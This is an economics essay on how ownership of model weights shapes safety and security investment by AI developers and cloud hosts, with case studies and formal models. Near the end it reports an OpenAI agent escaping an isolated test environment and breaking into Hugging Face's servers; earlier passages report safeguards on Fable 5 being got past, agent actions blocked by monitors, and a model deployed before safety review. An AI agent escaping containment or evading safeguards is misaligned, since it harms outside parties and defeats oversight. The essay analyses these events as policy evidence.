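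The staff did move at Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, reports that Microsoft hired almost the whole team in March 2024, including two of the three founders. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the value of the deal at $650 million.

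Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in buying Inflection outright, because it didn't need a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. It argued that the people it had hired were ordinary "factors of production", and that Inflection still controlled its own products. The CMA disagreed, finding that Microsoft had acquired a team with shared projects, know-how and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people separately. It considered that acquiring such a team could count as a merger, even without other assets. It still cleared the deal, because Inflection was not a significant competitor.

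Inflection kept its intellectual property and could license it to others, but it turned from consumer products to selling AI to businesses. Its former team continued working on consumer AI at Microsoft. Both companies had rights to the same technology, but the consumer project moved with the team. This supports treating know-how as human capital, although it isn't a clean test because Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters and Inflection had already been planning a business service.

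A small extension of Schmitz's model shows how such moves could affect investment. Suppose that all the developer's work is know-how and that, after a split, a fraction p of it would go to the host with departing staff. The developer would lose that part, and the host could use it with its own share of the weights. With both valuations and costs at 1, the developer invests

a = ½(1 + r − p).

If each company owns half the weights, the developer invests 75 per cent of its first-best amount when none of the know-how would move to the host (p = 0), 50 per cent when half would (p = ½), and 30 per cent at p = 0.9, roughly the proportion of OpenAI staff who signed the letter. Know-how that could follow staff to the host therefore lowers the developer's investment in the same way as work that stays in the weights, and it also reduces what the developer could do alone.

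This formula describes the company's incentive to pay for know-how. The researchers' own incentive may be stronger, because the chance of working for Microsoft gives them another employer to bargain with. This matters especially for evaluation skill, because the possibility that evaluators will leave gives the developer less reason to train them and gives them more reason to train themselves.

### Weights lose value as new models appear

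Owning a machine can support a company's bargaining position for years, but weights lose much of their commercial value when a better model appears. The CMA similarly considers Inflection's intellectual property unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team keeps developing the products.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. On this task, a company left with only the older weights would have needed about 1.8 times as much skilled labour. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, so the ratio could be quite different for other work.

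Ageing weights hurt a host without its own research team more than the developer, which can train a successor while the host is left with a frozen copy. In the earlier case, the developer's work stays in the weights, the host's is know-how, and the developer owns 80 per cent. If everything the host could earn from its share falls by half, the developer's investment rises from 80 to 85 per cent of first best and the host's falls from 60 to 55 per cent. The developer invests more because it worries less about the host keeping the improved weights, and the host invests less because its share gives it less protection.

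A right to future models, which Microsoft has under its OpenAI licence, can slow this decline. But that right has value only if OpenAI keeps producing good models, so a breakdown that drove away its researchers would also reduce the licence's value.

Depreciation also changes how to classify alignment training. The developer has to repeat the training for each new model, so its results in any one set of weights may be useful for only a year or two. The training recipe can improve one generation of models after another. Over a long partnership, much of the value of alignment work may therefore lie in know-how, even though each round of training produces physical capital.

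### Can a contract transfer know-how?

Microsoft's right to OpenAI's "confidential methods" appears to be meant to turn know-how into something a company can keep. This can work for what people can write down, such as code, training settings and records of failed experiments. If Microsoft can use these after a split, they count as embodied work under the theory's test, even though they aren't in the weights.

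Anthropic's behaviour suggests that written information can be very valuable. It let METR study its internal research data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

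Anthropic would have little reason to hide this material if only its own staff could use it. But the competitors it had in mind employ experienced researchers, who can fill in what a document leaves out. A host with a weaker research team would gain less from the same material.

Schmitz assumes know-how is an "eye-opener", meaning that the other party can make full use of it as soon as somebody explains it. The Inflection deal suggests know-how about AI models is harder to pass on. Inflection still owned its technology after its team left, yet Microsoft had to agree to lend some of the team back for engineering support. If the owner of the technology needed that help, a licence alone is unlikely to give another company everything the team knew.

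Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the Inflection licence for a different reason, to let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. A right to methods can therefore matter most after researchers have moved, because it removes a legal obstacle to using know-how they already have. In the formula above, it would raise p, the fraction of know-how that the host could use after hiring the developer's staff.

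Either effect weakens the developer's incentive. With equal shares, valuations and costs of 1 and no movement of staff, a right that let the host keep half of the developer's know-how would reduce the developer's investment from 75 to about 63 per cent of first best. The developer's researchers would also have a reason to write less down. This could be a serious problem for safety work, since good records of how a safeguard works also help the host run the model safely while the partnership lasts.

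### When AI does the research

If AI models learn to do the work of researchers, some of the researchers' know-how could also move into the weights. Whoever held the weights after the developer and cloud host split would then have that know-how too.

METR's assessment is the most direct evidence that this has begun. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

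If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, these figures imply that AI is responsible for 0.8 out of 2, or roughly 40 per cent of current progress. With METR's wider range for the speed-up, the share is between about 18 and 53 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because AI already gave some help during the earlier period. But a holder of the weights might not be able to reproduce that 40 per cent, because researchers still direct the models and check their work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

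If, for example, the embodied fraction of the developer's work rose from zero to 0.4 while the host's stayed at zero, the developer's investment with equal shares would fall from 75 to 65 per cent of first best. The developer's best share would rise from 50 to about 66 per cent. AI that can do research therefore gives a developer more reason to keep control of its weights and makes a host's licence more valuable.

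The licence would have to cover models that the developer never releases, because these may be the ones it uses for its most important research. Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's internal models by the end of 2030. It would then keep the products but not the models that contain the most research skill.

Safety skill may be moving into the weights more slowly than other research skill. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research, including designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do better where a computer can check the answer, as with the fine-tuning program in METR's experiment.

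If that difference lasts, a host that kept the weights after a split could use them to make a model faster or more capable, but would still need experienced people to judge whether the result was safe.

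## What do developers and cloud hosts each invest in model safety and security?

Developers do most of the work of making a model behave safely, and cloud hosts do most of the work of protecting the machines it runs on. Both control access, watch for misuse and run checks before a release. The main evidence for this division is what the companies publish about themselves, which shows who has taken on a task more clearly than how well they do it.

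| Work | Developer | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Trains the model to behave safely and tests it for dangerous abilities | Tests its own models and some of its partners' |
| Access to the weights | Limits which of its staff and programs can use them | Limits which of its staff can reach the machines |
| Theft over the network | Watches its own systems and limits outgoing data | Runs the network and looks for intruders |
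| Protected hardware | Encrypts the weights and may hold the key | Supplies the machines and guards them physically |
| Misuse by customers | Filters and monitors its own service | Filters and monitors its platform |
| Release | Decides whether to release the model | Decides whether to offer it |

### Safety frameworks

Developers publish frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses a threshold.

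Anthropic's equivalent has changed more. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each level required. Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in February, saying it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, is built around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry.

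Microsoft, Amazon and Google have frameworks too, because they also develop models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) aims to identify highly capable models before their risks emerge, and makes security the foundation for everything else. Amazon's February 2025 framework covers the frontier models Amazon develops, and Google's was written for its own models. A promise to protect Gemini or Nova doesn't commit Google or Amazon to protecting Claude equally well, although a partner's weights may benefit from the same guards and network tools.

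### Guarding the weights

In May 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
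| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies. They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to let fewer people use them. The first recommendation conflicts with the commercial trend of serving a model from several clouds. Anthropic serves Claude from three, which improves its bargaining position with each host but puts more copies of the weights in more places.

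RAND's levels have since become a common benchmark. Google's framework uses them to recommend how well to protect a model at each capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including more than 100 security controls. It aimed to stop most criminal groups but said its security standard did not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. The developer can choose the limit, but in a rented data centre the control also depends on the host's network and the host's staff responding to alarms.

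Protected hardware reduces the developer's dependence on the host. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the data centre. A machine there produces a signed report of its hardware and software, and the developer's key server checks the report before releasing the decryption key. The machine then decrypts the weights only in protected memory, which the host's administrators can't read. OpenAI called for this kind of protection for AI chips in May 2024, when Nvidia was already selling chips that supported part of it.

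This technology also weakens the host's bargaining position, because a host without the key can't run the model after the partnership ends. But the developer still has to trust the host to guard the building. In October 2025, security researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of these systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It is hard to specify in a contract how carefully the host should supervise the people who repair the machines.

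### When the host sells the model

A developer that sells directly to customers can see how they use its model and can suspend them. When a host sells the model through its own platform, the developer may not see who the customers are or what they ask.

Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its platform for AI models, described this arrangement in 2025. A developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the software into accounts that only the Bedrock team can use. The developer can't read customers' requests or the model's answers. This reassures customers with confidential data, but it leaves Amazon to notice misuse that the developer might understand better.

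Microsoft's service for OpenAI models worked similarly. Microsoft ran the models separately from OpenAI's own services, filtered requests and answers, and could keep suspicious material for up to 30 days for its staff to review. In its guidance on responsibility for AI, Microsoft commits to operating and securing the platform, and shares with the customer the responsibility for designing, tuning and integrating models. Customers are responsible for their own usage policies and access controls. A single harmful request may therefore pass through safeguards from three organisations, each of which could assume that another will catch it.

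Hosts also build filters that work with many models. In a 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft reported turning on its content filter by default for customers using Meta's Llama 2 on its platform. This fits the earlier argument that hosts have good reason to invest in protections they can sell to everyone. It doesn't show that they neglect protections for a single developer, because a general filter would make commercial sense whether or not they did.

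Microsoft also checks models before it sells them. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers reviews of every flagship model added to its OpenAI service. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT. These covered every major model added to the service, as well as Microsoft's Copilot assistants and its Phi models. The 2026 edition of the report describes new internal rules that separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that deploy it, with different requirements for models, platforms and applications.

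### The Deployment Safety Board

According to Microsoft's submission, Microsoft and OpenAI could also make some safety decisions together through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose process they established in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Teams from the companies documented in detail the risks they had found and what they had done about them, and the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each model again as part of a finished product.

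If neither company could release a model without the board's approval, each had something close to a veto over deployment. Yet at least one model was used before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft ran an early version of GPT-4 in a small test of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. The test came up again in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that it was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board of directors to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

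The model in the Indian test may have posed little danger, but Microsoft had a working copy of it and the machines to run it. OpenAI could therefore object to the deployment but couldn't physically prevent it. In Schmitz's economic model, a veto always works, but a veto over software works only if the other company can't run the software alone, or would lose more by breaking the agreement than by waiting for approval.

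A second case involved the developer. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the board. According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, she checked with the company's general counsel and sent the model to the board anyway. If that is right, nobody bypassed the board, but the review depended on one executive checking a claim with a colleague.

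### Amazon and Fable 5

Amazon and Anthropic have not announced a similar board. In June 2026, a dispute over one of Anthropic's models reached the White House within days of the model's release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for general use and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number working on these safeguards. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards.

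Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models.

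Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes Amazon's approach seem more deliberate. In this account, Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11 to share a report on the problem, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

On June 12, the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours early that day, while a source at Anthropic said the company received 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce Department prohibiting Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline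 for everyone that night. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Amazon's report probably wasn't the only cause. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved 111. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

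### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that the flaw was narrow, that the software vulnerabilities involved were minor, and that no company could make a model completely resistant to such methods. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

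Anthropic reviewed Amazon's evidence with Amazon and the government, then reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

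Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and the company said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

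### Was Amazon alarmed, or competing?

In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) gives two explanations for Amazon's behaviour. The generous one is that Amazon's researchers were worried by what they found and the company wanted to keep the government informed. The other is that Amazon was harming a competitor, since it develops its own models and sells several companies' models through Bedrock. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". Dion Hinchcliffe, another analyst, argued that Amazon was behind in building frontier models and so had little to lose if the leader suffered a setback.

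Amazon did have a lot to lose as a shareholder. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Suppose the shutdown had cost Anthropic $100 in profit. With a stake of about 15 per cent, Amazon would have borne $15 of that, and it would also have lost fees from selling Claude. It would have gained overall only if it made more than this from customers who switched to its own models or to other companies it invests in, such as OpenAI.

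That calculation supports the first explanation, and so do the reports that Amazon went to Anthropic first and that Jassy raised concerns about every company's models. But the account of an accidental disclosure comes from people close to Amazon. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, also pointed out to Roytburg that the normal practice in computer security is to tell the developer about a flaw and give it time to fix it. Jassy must have known that relations between Anthropic and the government were bad, although he may not have expected export controls. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

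On either explanation, Amazon's testing was a safety investment by a host in a developer's model, and it led to a new filter that belongs to Anthropic. Schmitz's model includes the host's risk from such work but not the developer's. In this case, Anthropic had to withdraw its product for 18 days. A developer that expects this may tell its hosts less about its safeguards, for much the same reason that firms in Rosenkranz and Schmitz's model keep know-how to themselves.

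Anthropic responded publicly by cooperating more. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes common instructions for responding. Anthropic also promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock and to allow earlier government access to its most capable models.

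### Figures on spending and staff

Few of the companies' figures cover safety work alone, and no published figure shows what a host spends to protect a particular developer's weights.

Anthropic has given one of the most direct measures of a developer's investment in safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Anthropic cautioned that the figure doesn't represent its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, a researcher who spends a month looking for flaws in a test may use almost no computing power.

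Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also examines how well the company oversees the AI agents that work on its own systems. IT之家 reports that an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. These numbers show the scale of the monitoring, but not how many dangerous actions it missed.

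OpenAI's best-known figure for safety investment dates from July 2023, when it committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Even this numerical commitment was hard for outsiders to check, because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it.

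The hosts' figures are larger and less specific. In 2021, Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years, and Google promised $10 billion. Microsoft reported in 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. According to its 2026 transparency report, it also trained nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers in responsible AI, and more than 80 employees helped rewrite its internal standard. These efforts cover products ranging from email to medical software, and the public cannot work out how much of them protects OpenAI's models.

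Publication counts don't show how much developers invest in safety either. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which compares companies' research output, pointed out that it had missed posts on a separate Anthropic site for alignment research. They also noted that companies rarely publish their work on making language models more capable, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of general science. The safety share of a company's publications therefore depends heavily on what it chooses to keep secret.

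Public evidence can't show whether investment is balanced, because outsiders don't know what each company spends on a partnership's safety or what its first-best level of spending would be. Suppose a developer spends 6 on safety and its host spends 3. If their first-best levels are 12 and 6, each is spending 50 per cent of its first-best level and the partnership is balanced. If the levels are 8 and 12, the developer is at 75 per cent and the host at 25 per cent. Full accounts from both companies would reveal only the actual spending, the 6 and the 3. To estimate the first-best levels, outsiders would also need to know how much each extra unit of work reduces the chance of harm and what that reduction is worth to the two companies.

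### Closer and looser partnerships

There is more evidence about how companies organise safety work. Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's models and was its exclusive cloud provider for years, took part in decisions before release. It helped set the thresholds for review and worked with OpenAI on red teaming before launching the Bing chatbot. It also ran its own checks, filters and monitoring for the models it sold.

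Anthropic's partnerships seem looser, even though Amazon and Google own large stakes in it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first 12 companies to receive Mythos through Project Glasswing, but their main task was to find flaws in their own software. The best-documented case of Amazon testing Anthropic's safeguards came after Fable was on sale, and the shared system for judging jailbreaks came only after the shutdown.

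This difference fits the idea that a company invests more in a model it has lasting rights to use. But Microsoft also put OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software, so a harmful answer could damage its own products regardless of its licence rights. Microsoft's partnership also began earlier, which gave it longer to develop joint procedures. Two or three partnerships are too few to separate these explanations.

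Closer ties didn't guarantee more caution either. Microsoft ran the Indian test even though it had a joint board with OpenAI, and it could do so because it had close access to OpenAI's models. Amazon, which had looser ties to Anthropic, reported a flaw that Anthropic considered minor.

The April 2026 changes to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI may eventually provide a better test, because they loosened an existing partnership. If the licence and exclusivity encouraged Microsoft's safety work, its reviews of OpenAI's models should now become less thorough. If the reviews stay just as thorough, that would suggest Microsoft does them mainly to protect its own products and customers.

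## What changes when safety protects outsiders and depends on the weakest defence?

The first best in Hart's and Schmitz's models includes only the two parties' gains. An AI model that helps a criminal or escapes its developer's control can harm people who have no contract with the developer or the host. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality, and neither company has a reason to bargain over it.

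Suppose each unit of safety investment is worth 1 to the two companies together and another 1 to outsiders. With the cost function used earlier, the companies' joint optimum is for each to invest 1, while society's optimum is for each to invest 2. In the symmetric case with half shares and only human capital, each company invests 0.75, which is 75 per cent of the companies' optimum but only 37.5 per cent of society's. The next table gives each company's investment as a percentage of society's optimum.

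| Share of the benefit the companies capture | Half shares, human capital | Half shares, physical capital | The companies' own first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| Half | 37.5 | 25 | 50 |
| A tenth | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |

Investment is perfectly balanced in every cell. The last column shows the most that any ownership arrangement could achieve if the companies care only about their own gains.

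Benefits to outsiders can also change which ownership split is best. In the earlier human-capital example with valuations of 2 and 1, the companies do best when the developer holds 60 per cent of the weights. Full developer ownership would raise total investment from 2.8 to 3, but the extra work would cost the companies more than they gained from it. If outsiders gain at least 1 from each unit, society does best when the developer owns all the weights, although investment is then less balanced.

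### Cost cuts that no contract forbids

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, apply Hart's theory to services whose quality matters to the public. They ask when a government should run a prison itself and when it should hire a private company. The prison's manager can work on cutting costs, which usually harms quality, or on improving quality. No contract can specify either kind of work, and the prison's owner must approve any change.

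A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval. If effort e saves s(e) and reduces quality by q(e), the efficient effort satisfies s′(e) − q′(e) = 1, where 1 is the cost of another unit of effort. The private owner ignores the damage to quality and raises effort until s′(e) = 1, and so cuts too much. The owner earns money from better quality only by persuading the government to pay more, and gets only half of the gain. A public manager needs the government's approval both to cut costs and to improve quality, which prevents harmful cuts but weakens the incentive to look for improvements.

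Suppose a cost cut takes effort worth 4, saves 10 and does damage worth 8. Society loses 2, but a private owner gains 6 and goes ahead. A public manager could bargain only over the saving minus the damage, which is 2, and half of that doesn't cover the effort. Now suppose a quality improvement also takes effort worth 4 and adds 10. The private owner negotiates a payment of 5 and makes the improvement. If the government could achieve 40 per cent of it without the public manager, the manager would get half of the remaining 6 and wouldn't bother. Society's net gain is therefore 4 under private ownership and 0 under public ownership, but private ownership would do worse if there were no quality improvement to make.

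Hart and colleagues think prisons are close to the case that favours public ownership. Private prisons were about 10 per cent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. The main American accreditation body had 463 standards for prisons, but they were vague about the use of force and the quality of guards. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although different reporting practices may explain part of the gap. The contract for a private detention centre in New Jersey let the company hire former warehouse guards. When a riot began there in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that these few cases aren't systematic evidence.

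Similarly, a developer can shorten its pre-release tests and a host can leave a security job vacant without breaking a contract. But in the prison model the government bargains on the public's behalf, and nobody does that in a partnership between a developer and a host. Suppose shorter tests save the developer 10 but add 3 to the host's expected losses and 12 to outsiders'. Giving the host a veto would not prevent this, because the two companies together still gain 7, which they can share.

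Hart and colleagues also assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves. They say their model can easily handle the opposite case, in which private ownership looks worse. A serious AI accident could cost far more than the testing that would have prevented it.

### Who should own a public good?

Some safety work benefits both companies whichever of them owns the weights. For example, the developer and the host both gain if a model's good record keeps customers and regulators confident in AI. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, because one company's benefit doesn't reduce the other's and neither can exclude the other.

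Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, find that the party that values a public good most should own it, even if the other party invests in it. In their example, a government can spend 2 on improving a school. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children but can't do the work itself.

If the government owns the school, it will complete the improvement even without a deal, because by then it has already spent the 2. The charity gets its 5 either way, so it has no reason to pay. The government foresees this and doesn't invest. If the charity owns the school, neither side gets anything without a deal, because the charity needs the government to finish the work. They split the total value of 6 equally, so the government receives 3 for an investment of 2 and goes ahead.

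This differs from Schmitz's result for physical capital, where the party with the lower valuation should hold the larger share. In Schmitz's model, a party that owns none of the asset gets nothing if bargaining fails, whereas in Besley and Ghatak's it still benefits from whatever the owner completes. A host with a large stake in a developer is partly in the position Besley and Ghatak describe, because safer models protect the value of its shares even if bargaining fails.

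If safety were purely a public good, whichever company cared more about it should own the weights. When a project also produces private gains, Besley and Ghatak find that the investor may be the better owner, as in Hart's original theory. They also assume that the owner can't hand the project over during a dispute. Otherwise, the charity could give the school to the government and wait for the government to finish the work. Weights are easy to hand over, so this assumption may not hold for AI companies.

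The result also depends on equal bargaining power, as Schmitz (2012) shows in *Incomplete contracts and optimal ownership of public goods*. Let π be the charity's share of the gains from a deal, and θ_G and θ_N the government's and the charity's valuations. When both sides can invest, the government should own the project if

π·θ_G > (1 − π)·θ_N.

With valuations of 1 and 5, this means the government should own the project if the charity can claim more than five sixths of the gains. A charity with that much bargaining power would have a strong incentive to invest even if the government owned the project, because it would keep most of the extra value from its work. The government would have little reason to invest in a project the charity owned.

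Other changes to the bargaining do not always overturn Besley and Ghatak's result. Schmitz (2014), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered*, finds that it still holds if default payoffs work as outside options instead of threat points. But Schmitz also shows that if the parties must pay a cost before they can bargain, the government may be the better owner even when the charity values the project more. Kusterer and Schmitz, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, tested the theory in an experiment with 480 participants. Their results support Hart's general theory but raise doubts about how robust the public-good version is.

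For a developer and a host, bargaining power may matter as much as concern for safety. A developer that cares more about safety than its host does, but can dictate terms to the host, might get more security work from it by giving up some control.

### When the weakest defence decides

Schmitz adds the two parties' investments together, so a unit of effort from one has the same effect however little the other does. Protecting weights can be different because a thief needs only one copy, so excellent security at the developer achieves little if the host's is poor.

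In the extreme case, protection is worth min(a, b), the smaller of the two investments. Suppose each company has the same costs as before, ½a² and ½b², they split the value evenly, and neither has a default payoff. The developer then receives

½·min(a, b) − ½a².

If the host invests 0.2, the developer gains nothing by investing more than 0.2. Investing only 0.1 would reduce its payoff from 0.08 to 0.045, so it also chooses 0.2. The same reasoning applies to the host, so neither has a reason to change its investment. This holds whenever both companies invest the same amount, from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, another unit of investment costs each company more than the half unit it gets back.

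If both companies choose the same level x, their combined gain is x − x², which is highest at x = 0.5. The table compares this with Schmitz's additive value, again with no default payoffs.

| | Investments add up | Weakest defence decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value | a + b | min(a, b) |
| First-best investment for each | 1 | 0.5 |
| What each invests | 0.5 | The same amount, anywhere from 0 to 0.5 |
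| Percentage of first best | 50 | 0 to 100 |
| Combined gain | 0.75 (first best = 1) | 0 to 0.25 (first best = 0.25) |

When protection depends on the weakest defence, the two companies always invest equally, but both could invest nothing. They can also reach the first best without owning anything they could use alone, which is impossible when investments add up. Raising protection takes effort from both companies, so each bears half the cost, which matches its half of the benefit. Each needs confidence that the other will do its part. If the host invests first and the developer can see how much, the host should choose 0.5, knowing that the developer will match it. But the developer can't observe the host's security effort exactly, so it may invest less.

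An uneven division of the value now does harm. If one company receives 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent, the second will invest no more than 0.3, and the first has no reason to invest more than that.

Unequal costs also have the opposite effect to that in Schmitz's formula. If the host's costs are three times the developer's, the developer gets 75 per cent of the asset in the additive model. When safety depends on the weakest defence, the host should instead receive 75 per cent of the value, because both companies then invest 0.25, the best level for the pair. With an even split, the host would invest only about 0.17.

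Counting the benefit to outsiders again raises the level of safety that is best for society. If outsiders gain as much from protection as the companies do, that level is 1 for each company, and even perfect coordination between the companies achieves only half of it.

Real safety work falls between these cases. Protecting several copies of the same weights is close to the weakest-defence case, while misuse filters are closer to the additive one, because the host's filter can catch what the developer's misses. At the other extreme, where either company could do the whole job, Besley and Ghatak find that only the party that values the result more will invest, so investment isn't balanced.

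### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's software harmed a company outside its cloud partnerships. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

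Hugging Face isn't a party to OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft or Amazon. Dividing ownership of the weights differently among those three companies would not have given Hugging Face any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A different division might have changed how much the three spent on containing the agents, but they would have spent it only to protect themselves.

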